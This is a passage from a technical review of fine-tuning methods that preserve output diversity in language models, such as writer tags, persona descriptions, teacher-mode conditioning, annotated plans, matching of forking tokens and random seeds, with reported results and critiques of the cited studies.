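which is the mixture that pooled training tries to learn in one piece. The difference is that the developer now sets the proportions, $p(d \mid x)$, directly. To reproduce the demonstrators' spread, they should match the shares of people who would answer that kind of prompt. If only five of 100 writers answered programming questions, drawing from all 100 tags means imitating 95 people on a subject for which the model has no examples of their work.

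Tags protect only the differences between writers. The entropy of the responses to a prompt splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; D \mid x) + H(Y \mid x, D).$$

The last term is the variation within writers, which is the average uncertainty about a response once we know who wrote it. The mutual information $I(Y; D \mid x)$ is the variation between writers, or how much knowing the writer reduces uncertainty about the response.

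Our 80/20 split between prose and lists has 0.72 bits of entropy, but quite different groups of people could produce it. The table shows three. The last column gives the share of lists that a perfectly trained tagged model would produce at temperature 0.5, if tags are drawn in proportion and the format again depends on a single token.

| Who writes lists | Between writers (bits) | Within writers (bits) | Lists at temperature 0.5 |
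|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the writers, every time | 0.72 | 0 | 20% |
| Half of the writers, 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.49 | 15% |
| All the writers, 20% of the time | 0 | 0.72 | 6% |

A low temperature sharpens each writer's own distribution but doesn't change how often each writer's tag is drawn. If a fifth of the writers always use lists and the rest never do, 20% of the tagged model's answers will still use lists, whereas a pooled model at the same temperature would use them about 6% of the time. Tags make no difference if all the writers have the same habits.

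Using the same tag for every prompt removes the benefit. If a product always uses the tag of someone who writes only prose, it will never produce a list, whatever the temperature. Leaving the tag out is also risky, because the model will not have been trained on untagged prompts unless the developer removed the tag from some training examples.

### Codes, descriptions and earlier answers

The kinds of tag differ in how much they require from each person and in whether they work for people outside the training data.

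| Tag | Data needed from each person | New people | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Enough to learn their habits from nothing | Impossible without more training | The code can be anonymous, but anyone who has it can imitate the person |
| Persona description | Less, if similar people really do answer alike | Possible, but unreliable for individuals | A rare combination of attributes can identify someone |
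| Earlier answers | A few at the time of use, plus a training set with several answers from each of many people | Possible if they supply examples | The person's own words are in every prompt |

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared identity codes with demographic descriptions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individual people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The data covered 2,614 raters, who gave about 40 to 50 ratings each on four of the tasks and nearly 350 each on safety. For raters who appeared in the training data, stating their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. An identity code improved them much more, and adding the description to it gave no further gain. For new raters, neither kind of tag made a noticeable difference.

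The descriptions seem to have worked mainly as identifiers for individual people. The improvement was largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. This also matters for privacy, because deleting names from a dataset does not make people anonymous if their descriptions still single them out.

Codes also helped most on texts where people's ratings varied widely, and there the model with codes came closest to the real distribution of ratings. However, a rating on a scale of three or five points is much simpler than a written response, and 40 examples may not be enough to learn how someone writes. Whether codes or descriptions work better may also depend on the dataset, since Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues in which descriptions worked better.

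### Learning from earlier answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models to use earlier answers as the tag. Each training sequence describes a task, then lists many outputs from the same source in random order. For a survey respondent, the sequence contains the questions and that person's answers. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the outputs only, and training lasts for one pass. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. It also has the earlier outputs when it predicts each later one, so it learns to adjust to the particular source. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, which teaches the model to work from examples alone.

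The researchers drew the tasks from more than 40 datasets. Many contained survey answers or text ratings from real people, while others contained poems, synthetic data or random draws from numerical distributions. They trained the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on some of the datasets and tested them on the rest.

The table shows results averaged over the three models. The first column of results is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The other columns show the number of different valid outputs among 100 samples on tasks that a program can check.

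| Model | Distance from target | Valid and different: description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Released instruction-tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum data, loss on first output only | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Spectrum Tuning beat both the base and the instruction-tuned model in every column. But the version with loss only on the first output, which is close to ordinary SFT with the description as the prompt, matched the target distributions just as well and produced as many different valid outputs from a description alone. The better match therefore seems to come mostly from training on tasks with many valid answers. Training on the later outputs helped when the model received examples at the time of use, raising the number of different valid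 outputs from 33.0 to 42.1. None of these runs removed both the descriptions and the examples, so they don't provide a direct comparison with pooled training.

The gains in imitating a particular person were modest. Given up to 21 earlier answers from a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the tuned Gemma model predicted the next answer correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The loss improved more clearly, from 1.50 for the base model to 1.36 for the tuned model, which suggests that the probabilities became more accurate even though the top guess was right only slightly more often.

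Sorensen and colleagues also tested temperatures from 0.5 to 10, and their models still produced more distinct valid outputs than the other models did at their best temperatures. In a test with human annotators on the NoveltyBench prompts, the tuned Gemma model gave more answers that were both usable and distinct than either the base or the instruction-tuned version. On 100 prompts from another collection, it did no better than the base model. Many of those prompts had specific requirements, such as an answer in five words, which the tuned models often missed. On standard tests of ability, the tuned models scored about the same as their base models and generally below the instruction-tuned ones.

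The researchers used special tokens to mark where the description and outputs begin. When they gave these tokens random starting values instead of values from the instruction-tuned model, the number of different valid outputs from a description fell from 36.7 to 21.0. An identity code added as a new token would also start without any meaning, so it is probably safer to write codes as ordinary text, as Orlikowski and colleagues did.

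### Tagging teacher models

When the demonstrations come from several language models, the tag can name the teacher. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models this way and then sampled equally from each tag. If two methods solve a problem with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $k$ attempts divided equally between them solve it with probability

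$$1 - (1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}.$$

Suppose one method solves a problem on 30% of attempts, the other never does, and we can't tell which is which. If we make sixteen attempts, eight with each method, at least one succeeds 94% of the time. A pooled model that picks a method at random for each attempt does almost as well, at 93%. But a pooled model that uses the same method for all sixteen attempts at a problem, and picks the right one for half of the problems, succeeds only 50% of the time. Tags are therefore most useful when a pooled model uses only one method on each problem.

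Wu and colleagues found this commitment in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They trained models on about 97,000 solutions by depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another, and 65,000 by breadth-first search, which advances many lines together. On many test problems, the pooled models used one method almost every time, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both kinds of solution. With tags and equal sampling, the models used each method close to half the time on every problem.

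Training a separate model for each method raised pass@1024 by up to 8% over pooled training, and by up to 20% on problems that only one method could solve. Accuracy on a single attempt was the same or slightly lower. A single tagged model also beat pooled training at most sizes, but by less than the separate models did. As a control, the researchers divided the data into two random groups. This sometimes helped, but never as much as dividing by search method. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from having two somewhat different models.

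On mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues used solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Training on both sets of solutions pooled together worked no better than training on the better teacher's alone, and sometimes worse. With tags, the same data improved pass@k on MATH500 by up to 10% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 15% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Here a single tagged model generally beat separate models, probably because the teachers' solutions share much of their mathematics.

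With training on longer solutions from a different pair of teachers, 256 samples from the tagged models solved as many AIME 2025 problems as 1,024 samples from the pooled model. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. All of these tests measure success over many attempts. Equal sampling is also not meant to reproduce the proportions in the training data, which were about 60/40 in Countdown, for example.

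### Survey groups and single authors

Opinion surveys are a natural source of tagged data because they record who gave each answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each tag named one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South or people who didn't finish high school. For each question and group, the researchers trained the model to give each answer option a probability equal to its share of the group's real answers.

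They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is like total variation except that mistakes count for more when they move probability further along an ordered scale. On survey topics outside the training data, the best prompt gave a distance of 0.173 for Llama-2-7B and 0.138 for Llama-3-70B, and fine-tuning reduced these to 0.106 and 0.094. Equal probabilities for all the options would give 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents about 0.031. The paper reports an improvement of 32% to 46%, but its averages for the four models work out at 32% to 40%. The gains carried over to a survey by another organisation.

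The main comparison doesn't include a model trained without group labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning how Americans answer surveys in general. But Suh and colleagues did test whether the labels mattered by giving the model the wrong level of education. The fine-tuned model's error tended to grow with the real difference between the two education groups, while the base model's did not. The fine-tuned model also improved on groups missing from its training data. For people aged 18 to 29, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096, although no age group had appeared in training.

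This seems to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, whose descriptions were useless for predicting the answers of new people. Both results can be right if most variation lies within groups. A description may then predict the average answers of people under 30 but be nearly useless for predicting those of a particular 25-year-old. Neither study tested written responses.

Work on imitating authors has tested writing, using real individuals as subjects. It uses an extreme form of conditioning, fine-tuning a separate model for each author, so choosing a model replaces adding a tag. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had judges compare passages by AI with passages by writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. When the AI was prompted with instructions and examples to imitate an author, expert judges preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time for quality and 72.0% for faithfulness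 to the author's style. After the AI was fine-tuned on the author's work, both experts and ordinary readers preferred its passages.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), MFA-trained readers at first thought a human imitation of the novelist Junot Díaz was closer to his voice than a model's. After fine-tuning on his complete works, the model picked up his mix of English and Spanish slang, and the readers preferred its version. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can capture an individual's manner without lowering judged quality, at least when the training data covers a whole career. But the study measured preference, not diversity, and did not test training one model on several authors. Maintaining a separate model for every author also becomes expensive as the number of authors grows.

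### When the tags don't work

A model may learn to ignore its tags if every training prompt has only one response, because it can memorise the response to each prompt without using the tag. Having several people answer the same prompt removes this shortcut, because only the tag then indicates whose response follows.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version of the problem in *Semantic Flow Regularization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 170,000 replies in nine styles, with prompts that described the style rather than an individual writer. They report that changing the style for the same question often changed only the greeting. To measure this, they generated one reply in each style and computed Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among the nine replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap in four-word sequences was 0.45 after ordinary tagged SFT and 0.42 with an additional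 training loss. Some overlap was appropriate because all the replies drew on the same source article, so the overlap among real replies by nine different people would be a better standard than zero.

Held-out demonstrations offer a more direct test. The developer computes the loss of each one under its author's tag, then under the mixture of all the tags:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x, d) - \log_2 \sum_{d'} p(d' \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, d')\right].$$

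If the model has learned each writer perfectly, $\Delta$ equals the variation between writers. If a fifth of the writers always use lists and the rest never do, the choice of format alone should contribute 0.72 bits. A value near zero means either that the model does not use the tags or that the writers hardly differ. Repeating the calculation without the first sentence of each response would show whether the model has learned only the greetings.

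Stereotyping is harder to notice because the overall spread can look right. Suppose younger writers use lists 25% of the time and older writers 15%, with equal numbers of each. A stereotyped model might use lists 40% of the time when imitating younger writers and never when imitating older ones. The real writers and the model both use lists 20% of the time overall, with a total entropy of 0.72 bits. But differences between the groups account for about 0.01 bits of that entropy in the real writers and 0.24 bits in the model, so comparing these two amounts reveals the exaggeration.

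Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found both exaggeration and a loss of coverage. They wrote 1,144 synthetic personas from 26 kinds of attribute, had models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people. They measured coverage as the share of real people whose answers were close to those of at least one simulated persona. Coverage was 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.16 for a version fine-tuned further on literary characters, which chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. Further persona training of Qwen3-32B reduced coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. These models had already been through instruction tuning, so the results don't show what tags would do for a base model. The narrowing also depends on the task, since the fine-tuned Llama used more of the scale than the original when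 it rated moral dilemmas.

The exaggeration appeared in the gap between personas described as high and low on a trait. For Qwen3-32B, this gap averaged 13.7 standard deviations, while differences between human groups are usually below 0.5. That comparison overstates the problem, because the human groups were not chosen for their scores on the trait. The top and bottom thirds of a bell curve of human scores would differ by about 4 standard deviations, which is still far less than the model's gap.

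More detailed descriptions may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to personas made them more alike in the models' internal representations. Differences between personas also correlated weakly or negatively with real disagreements between the corresponding groups of people. In tasks such as predicting responses to advertisements, simple personas did better than more detailed ones written by experts.

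Some writers will have too few demonstrations for the model to learn much about them from their tag. How many written responses are enough is unknown, and the studies above range from about 40 ratings per person to an author's complete works. A developer can check whether each writer has enough by holding back some of their demonstrations and comparing the tagged model's reference loss on them with a pooled model's. If the tagged model does worse for a writer, that writer probably needs a tag shared with similar people.

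Quality can also vary from tag to tag. In the ordinary SFT model that Peng and colleagues tested, a judge model scored four of the styles between 4.31 and 4.82 out of 5 for relevance, and between 2.86 and 4.73 for how strongly the reply showed its style. These scores don't measure factual accuracy, but accuracy is likely to vary when the tags stand for real people, because a model that faithfully imitates a careless writer will copy the writer's errors. Asking the same factual questions under every tag would show which tags are unsafe to use. Drawing tags in proportion will give some users the weaker ones.

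### Changing the system prompt instead of the model

A developer can get some of this variety without retraining by changing the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built sets of ten system prompts and drew one at random, with equal probability, for each response. Each prompt acts as a tag, and the variation in responses again splits into variation between prompts and variation within each prompt.

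Their method, called SEPO, uses a language model to write and revise candidate prompts. It excludes candidates whose responses fall below a quality threshold. It estimates how differently the model behaves under each candidate, then adds the one furthest from its nearest neighbour among the default prompt and the prompts already chosen. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four collections of creative tasks, including some mathematics. A judge model scored the responses from 1 to 5.

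| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| Ten prompts, no optimisation | 3.50 | 2.95 |
| Ten prompts chosen by SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 |

Ten unoptimised prompts gave about two-thirds of the gain in diversity with about half the loss in quality, so they are sensible to try first. Chen and colleagues also varied the temperature for one of the models, and ordinary sampling remained much less diverse even at high temperatures. The prompts also worked on larger models. Ten prompts that SEPO found with Qwen3-1.7B raised the diversity score of Qwen3-32B by 1.28 points on one collection and lowered quality by only 0.11.

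For a developer who mainly wants a range of ideas, using system prompts is much cheaper than collecting tagged demonstrations, and no published head-to-head test shows that trained tags would do better. System prompts are less suited to reproducing how a population answers. SEPO chooses prompts because they make the model behave differently and weights them equally, so the resulting mixture need not match how real people answer. Prompts also can't elicit ways of answering that the model can no longer produce, whereas fine-tuning on tagged demonstrations can teach them.

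## Conditioning on a sampled plan when demonstrators are not labelled

Most instruction datasets don't record who wrote each response, so a developer can't tell the model whom to imitate. But a program can still find differences among the responses. A language model can label each one with its topic or approach, a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups, or training can assign them to tokens that have no meaning at first. When someone uses the finished model, one of these labels comes before the answer and acts as a short plan for it.

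### Learning to follow plans without learning which to choose

Springer and colleagues designed annotation-anchored training to keep the base model's choice of approach and take only the execution from the demonstrators. They start with the pretraining documents, splitting each one at its blank lines and having an existing language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, write a few tags for every passage, such as its topic, setting, action, tone or the people in it. For a passage in which a Mrs. Sinclair announces that she must leave for the city, the tags include "family relationships" as the topic and "departure" as the action. The tags go right before their passage, so the model learns to predict from the text so far what the next passage might be about, and then to write it.

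For SFT, the same annotator tags every response, and each training sequence consists of the prompt $x$, the tags $z$ and the response $y$. The model reads the tags, but the loss skips them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, z_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

A user of the finished model supplies only a prompt. The model samples its own tags, then writes a response to fit them. A program can delete the tags before anyone reads the response.

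If $p_0(z \mid x)$ is the base model's distribution over plans, the method aims for

$$p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_0(z \mid x)\, q(y \mid z, x).$$

Masking the tags protects the first factor, the choice of plan. Training on the response teaches the second, how a demonstrator would carry out a given plan. In the first section's example, the base model's split between prose, lists and imagined interviews was 50/30/20. A loss that included the tags would teach it the demonstrators' 80/20 split. With the tags masked, no example directly trains the choice, so the split should stay near 50/30/20.

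Masking doesn't freeze the plans completely. The same weights produce the tags and the response, so an update that improves the response can also shift the tags. To keep the tags well formed, Springer and colleagues also included the type of each tag, such as "location", in the loss for 0.3% of examples, but still excluded its value.

A deeper difficulty is that the model has to apply the demonstrators' skill to plans they never chose. If no demonstrator wrote an interview, for example, the SFT data contains no example of a good one.

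### How much variety came back

To test the method, Springer and colleagues trained a second set of models with tags in the pretraining text, then fine-tuned them on the same examples as the small models from the first section. The table adds the tagged models' entropies on the story test to the earlier figures.

| Parameters | Ordinary base model | After standard SFT | Annotated base model | After anchored SFT | Share of the lost entropy recovered |
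|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 8.51 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 8.27 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.27 | 8.30 | 85% |

At 2.5 billion parameters, standard SFT lost $8.56 - 6.88 = 1.68$ from the ordinary base model's entropy. The anchored model scored 1.42 higher than standard SFT, and

$$\frac{8.30 - 6.88}{8.56 - 6.88} = \frac{1.42}{1.68} \approx 0.85.$$

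This is the source of the claim that the method closes about 85% of the gap. The remaining loss is 0.26, about a sixth of what standard SFT lost.

The 85% figure is the best of the three model sizes, and at 1 billion parameters the method closed only a little over half of the gap. The figure also depends on measuring the gap in entropy. If the entropies are in bits, as in the paper's description of its SimpleStories data, the effective number of labels per attribute is about 377 for the base model, 118 after standard SFT and 315 with anchoring. Measured in effective labels, the method closes 76% of the gap.

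Comparing each anchored model with its own annotated base model shows more clearly how well the mask worked. The largest model went from 8.27 to 8.30, so SFT did not measurably reduce its variety. The two smaller models lost 0.64 and 0.60. This could mean that larger models better separate choosing a plan from executing it, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct wrote the tags, labelled the finished stories and rated their quality, so its biases could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5.4 judge how varied the 2.5-billion-parameter models' stories were.

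| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 5.07 | 6.88 | 7.39 | 6.94 | 6.41 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.13 | 8.36 | 8.10 | 7.39 | 6.80 |

The anchored model scored higher at every temperature, but at 1.0 its lead was 0.71, half the 1.42 that the first judge found. The standard model did not reach the anchored model's best score at any temperature, so raising the temperature would not have achieved the same result. The first judge's quality ratings also favoured the anchored model, which wrote much more varied stories at any given level of quality.

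Low temperatures still reduce the anchored model's variety, because it samples the tags at the same temperature as the rest of the text. When a program draws writers' tags at random instead, the temperature doesn't affect which tag comes up. A developer could try sampling the tags at temperature 1 and the response at a lower temperature, though Springer and colleagues did not test this.

In one sample, standard SFT wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. An anchored model sampled the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein" and wrote about a young woman named Amira who is drawn to a mysterious figure, but later called the two Mir Hussein and Abbey. The plan made the story more original, but a model this small couldn't keep track of its characters. Larger models may be better at following unusual plans.

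On three collections of more general requests, including NoveltyBench, the anchored models' responses were also further apart in embedding space than those of standard SFT models. On NoveltyBench and on real conversations from WildChat, larger anchored models gave more varied responses, whereas variety usually decreases with model size after SFT.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

The 2.5-billion-parameter anchored model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, against 62.4% for standard SFT. The averages are close largely because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, on which the anchored model led by 65.5% to 57.2%. It trailed on seven of the other eight tests, and without BoolQ the averages are 61.8% and 63.1%. This loss of about one point, if it is real, is small, but it is larger than the gap between the overall averages.

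Evaluations of this kind usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so they may not involve sampling a plan. GSM8K is a more relevant check because the model has to write out a solution. The anchored model scored 36.4% on it and the standard one 35.4%, but at the two smaller sizes the anchored models scored half a point lower than the standard ones. Neither kind of test measures how often a sampled plan conflicts with a detailed request, such as one for a story set in Norway.

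Most of the extra computation is in annotating the pretraining text, before SFT. This took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, while pretraining the 2.5-billion-parameter model took about two days on similar hardware. The computation needed for annotation doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as models get bigger. A developer can also reuse the tags for later models. Springer and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens equal, counting the tags, so the annotated models trained on less actual text.

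### What someone with an existing model can do

Annotated pretraining matters because a mask can preserve a varied distribution over plans only if the model already has one. Springer and colleagues tested this by starting from an ordinary base model and adding tags only during SFT. At 1 billion parameters, entropy was 7.06, compared with 6.64 for standard SFT and 7.67 for the full method, so omitting annotated pretraining removed about 60% of the full method's gain over standard SFT.

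This run also differed from the full method in that its loss included the tags. Some such change was necessary because a model that has never seen the tags can't write them. But the model therefore learned the demonstrators' choice of plan, and the comparison can't separate the effect of annotated pretraining from the effect of masking the tags.

Sampling the tags matters as much as training on them. When the fully trained 2.5-billion-parameter model had to answer without tags, its entropy fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of standard SFT. The two smaller models fell below standard SFT, to 6.26 and 6.48. Some of this drop may come from the unfamiliar format, because tags had come before every response during SFT.

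Someone who fine-tunes a released base model therefore can't expect the 85% result. They can add tags during SFT alone, which gave about 40% of the gain in the 1-billion-parameter test, or continue pretraining on annotated text before SFT. Nobody has published a test of the second option for this method, and it is unclear how much annotated text it would take. The largest model in the study also had only 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, so the evidence doesn't cover the larger models that most developers would start from.

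Adding tags during SFT may still suit a developer who wants to reproduce the demonstrators' spread. In that case the loss should include the tags, because the model needs to learn how often the demonstrators used each plan.

The tags should describe choices that the prompt leaves open. Springer and colleagues used topics, characters and settings because they were mainly interested in creative writing. They suggest that a tag for mathematics could name the proof strategy or key idea, but they did not try this. A tag that names the final answer would be useless as a plan, because the model would have to solve the problem before writing the tag.

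### Finding groups in unlabelled data

A developer who doesn't know which choices to describe can let an algorithm look for groups. Wu and colleagues, whose tags for teacher models improved results over many attempts, also tried to recover such tags from unlabelled solutions. For each demonstration they computed the gradient

$$g(x, y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the direction in which training on that example would move the model's weights. They compressed these very long vectors with a random projection, clustered them, and treated each cluster as a mode. Two solutions end up together if they would teach the model similar things.

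To check the method, they clustered mathematics solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, without using the teachers' names. The clusters matched the teachers with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and wrong assignments) of 98.7%. Training with the cluster labels gave nearly the same pass@k as training with the true names. On NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset with no known modes, clustering improved pass@k by up to 10% over standard fine-tuning.

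Two teacher models with strong habits are easy to separate, but forty people who follow one style guide would be much harder. The gradient also depends on the prompt, so in a mixed dataset the clusters could divide poems from code. Those clusters would be useless as plans, because the prompt already shows whether the user wants a poem. Comparing only responses to the same or very similar prompts would reduce this problem.

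Wu and colleagues found that even dividing the data randomly sometimes helped on Countdown. Any test of discovered clusters therefore needs random groups as a control. On NuminaMath, they compared clustering only with standard fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from finding real modes.

### Letting training match tokens to solutions

If every prompt has several solutions, the model can learn to group them during training. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) reserves a few special tokens that go before a solution and have no meaning at first. A forking token is a word that determines which line of reasoning a solution follows. These words often come deep inside a long solution, where sampling rarely changes them. The reserved tokens are "global" because they move that choice to the start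 of the solution.

Their method, set supervised fine-tuning, assigns the solutions to tokens afresh at every training step. With tokens $g_1, \dots, g_N$ and solutions $r_1, \dots, r_M$ to a prompt $x$, it computes the loss $\ell$ of every solution under every token. It then finds the assignment

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(r_j \mid x, g_{\sigma(j)}),$$

where $\sigma(j)$ is the token for solution $j$ and no two solutions may share a token. Finally, the model trains on each solution after its assigned token.

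Suppose there are two tokens, and a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution with these losses:

| | Algebraic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Token 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Both solutions have a lower loss under token 1, but only one of them can be assigned to it. Pairing token 1 with the algebraic solution and token 2 with the geometric one gives a total loss of 2.4, while the reverse gives 2.3, so the method uses the reverse. Training then lowers those two losses, which makes the same assignment more likely next time. In this way, small accidental differences between the tokens can grow until each token is consistently paired with a different kind of solution.

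In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 1,000 questions with four solutions each, drawn from a pool written by several teacher models. They reserved six tokens, which gives 360 ways to assign a different token to each of a question's four solutions. The method used an efficient algorithm to find the best assignment without trying them all, and compared only the first 1,000 tokens of each solution. These two shortcuts kept the increase in training time small, from 6.1 hours to 6.5.

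The table compares three ways of training on the same solutions. It gives the percentage of AIME competition problems solved in one attempt and by a majority vote among six attempts. For set fine-tuning, each of the six attempts began with a different token.

| Training | 2024, one attempt | 2025, one attempt | 2024, vote of six | 2025, vote of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, random tokens | 58.23 | 51.96 | 73.94 | 70.00 |
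| Set fine-tuning, random assignment | 61.77 | 55.10 | 73.03 | 67.58 |
| Set fine-tuning, best assignment | 64.06 | 58.13 | 75.45 | 73.94 |

The full method beat ordinary SFT by 5.83 and 6.17 points on single attempts. (The paper's text gives 8.33% and 6.57%, which don't match its own results.) At least half of this gain also appeared with random assignment, so some other difference between the runs caused much of it, perhaps training on all four solutions to a question in the same step.

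The voting results are better evidence that the matching helps, because random assignment did slightly worse than ordinary SFT and the best assignment did better than both. Voting works better when attempts make different mistakes, which useful variety should produce. However, each competition has only 30 problems, so the largest of these gains over ordinary SFT amounts to little more than one problem.

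Jia and colleagues also tested whether raising the temperature could do the same for ordinary SFT. On AIME 2025, the ordinary SFT model needed a temperature of 1 and more attempts to solve as many different problems, and its accuracy fell both on single attempts and in votes.

It is less clear what the tokens control. After training with the best assignment, different tokens consistently produced solutions of different lengths, and the two that produced the shortest solutions were also less accurate. With random assignment, length and accuracy were about the same for every token. In a separate run with the same four teachers for every question, one token came to stand for DeepSeek-R1 and another for Gemini, although the method had no information about the source of any solution. The remaining tokens divided up solutions by GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium reasoning effort. So some of the variety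 may be in style and effort. The paper gives examples of different strategies but does not count the distinct methods the model used.

The gains were smaller for smaller models. Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 21.46% to 23.44% on AIME 2024 and from 21.98% to 23.13% on AIME 2025, but fell from 15.57% to 14.37% on programming problems outside the training subject. The method doesn't require several teachers. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote all four solutions to each of 1,000 programming questions, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 52.07% of test problems, compared with 47.13% for ordinary SFT, although both models also had a short round of reinforcement learning to help them choose a token.

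Jia and colleagues wanted correct answers and did not try to match the proportions in their data, but their method can be adapted to do so. If there are as many tokens as solutions to each prompt, every token gets exactly one solution per prompt, so drawing the tokens equally often reproduces the overall mix. If there are more tokens than solutions, a developer would need to draw each token as often as it appeared in training. For example, if two tokens each received 10% of the solutions and four each received 20%, drawing all six equally often would give the two rarer tokens a third of the output instead of a fifth.

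### Random strings as seeds

The simplest way to add a plan is to put a meaningless random string before each training example and a new one before each request. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this seed-conditioning. Its default seed was ten random capital letters, which allows about 140 trillion strings. Seed-conditioning requires no annotators or clustering, and it needs only one response per prompt.

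They tested it on four artificial tasks with rules that a program can check. In one, a hidden family tree has five parents with 500 children each, and every training example lists two siblings followed by their parent. The model has to produce new examples. The 50,000 training examples cover at most 4% of the about 1.25 million ordered combinations. To produce a valid example, the model must in effect choose a parent before it names the first child, even though the parent comes last. The other tasks involved finding triangles in a network and building scrambled descriptions of circles and lines.

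The score was the share of sampled outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. With seeds, both an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored well above zero even when they always chose the most likely next token. Without a seed, always choosing the most likely token gives the same output every time. Longer seeds gave higher scores.

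Seeds also worked better than ordinary sampling for Gemma. Without them, a noticeable share of the model's outputs were usually valid, but it scored almost zero because it kept repeating itself or its training data. For GPT-2, the advantage on two of the tasks depended on a common sampling setting that allows only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Nagarajan and colleagues examined the family-tree task more closely and found that the gain came from more varied output, since the model copied its training data about as often with seeds as without them.

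Their tentative explanation is that a seed lets the model commit to one plan from the start. Without a seed, the model has to keep many possible plans open and combine them to work out the probability of each next word. They say they don't yet understand why arbitrary strings have this effect. This is surprising because the seeds are unrelated to the responses, so using them wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that had learned the true distribution. But a model might learn to use them while memorising its training examples, since each seed identifies the example that follows.

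In the one test on ordinary text, seeds did not change the variety of GPT-2 models' summaries of news articles. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that summarising isn't open-ended enough. Another possible reason is that these models made only one pass through the data, so they trained on each seed only once, whereas the models in the artificial tasks trained until their scores stopped improving. If that is the reason, seeds would be a poor fit for SFT that uses a single pass to avoid narrowing the output.

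Random text can also change the output of a model that never trained with seeds. *Moir* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, generating text without a prompt, began with the same chat marker over 52% of the time. After one random token, no opening token appeared more than 0.66% of the time. These figures cover only the start of unprompted text, which may have little to do with the range of answers to a real question. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) includes a version for ordinary requests, in which the prompt contains a random string and an instruction to base any random choices on it.

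A developer who trains a model with seeds can check whether they affect its answers by sampling repeatedly from the same prompts, first with one fixed seed and then with fresh ones, at the same temperature. If the two sets of answers are equally varied, the seeds have no effect.

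## Loss functions that keep the output distribution flatter

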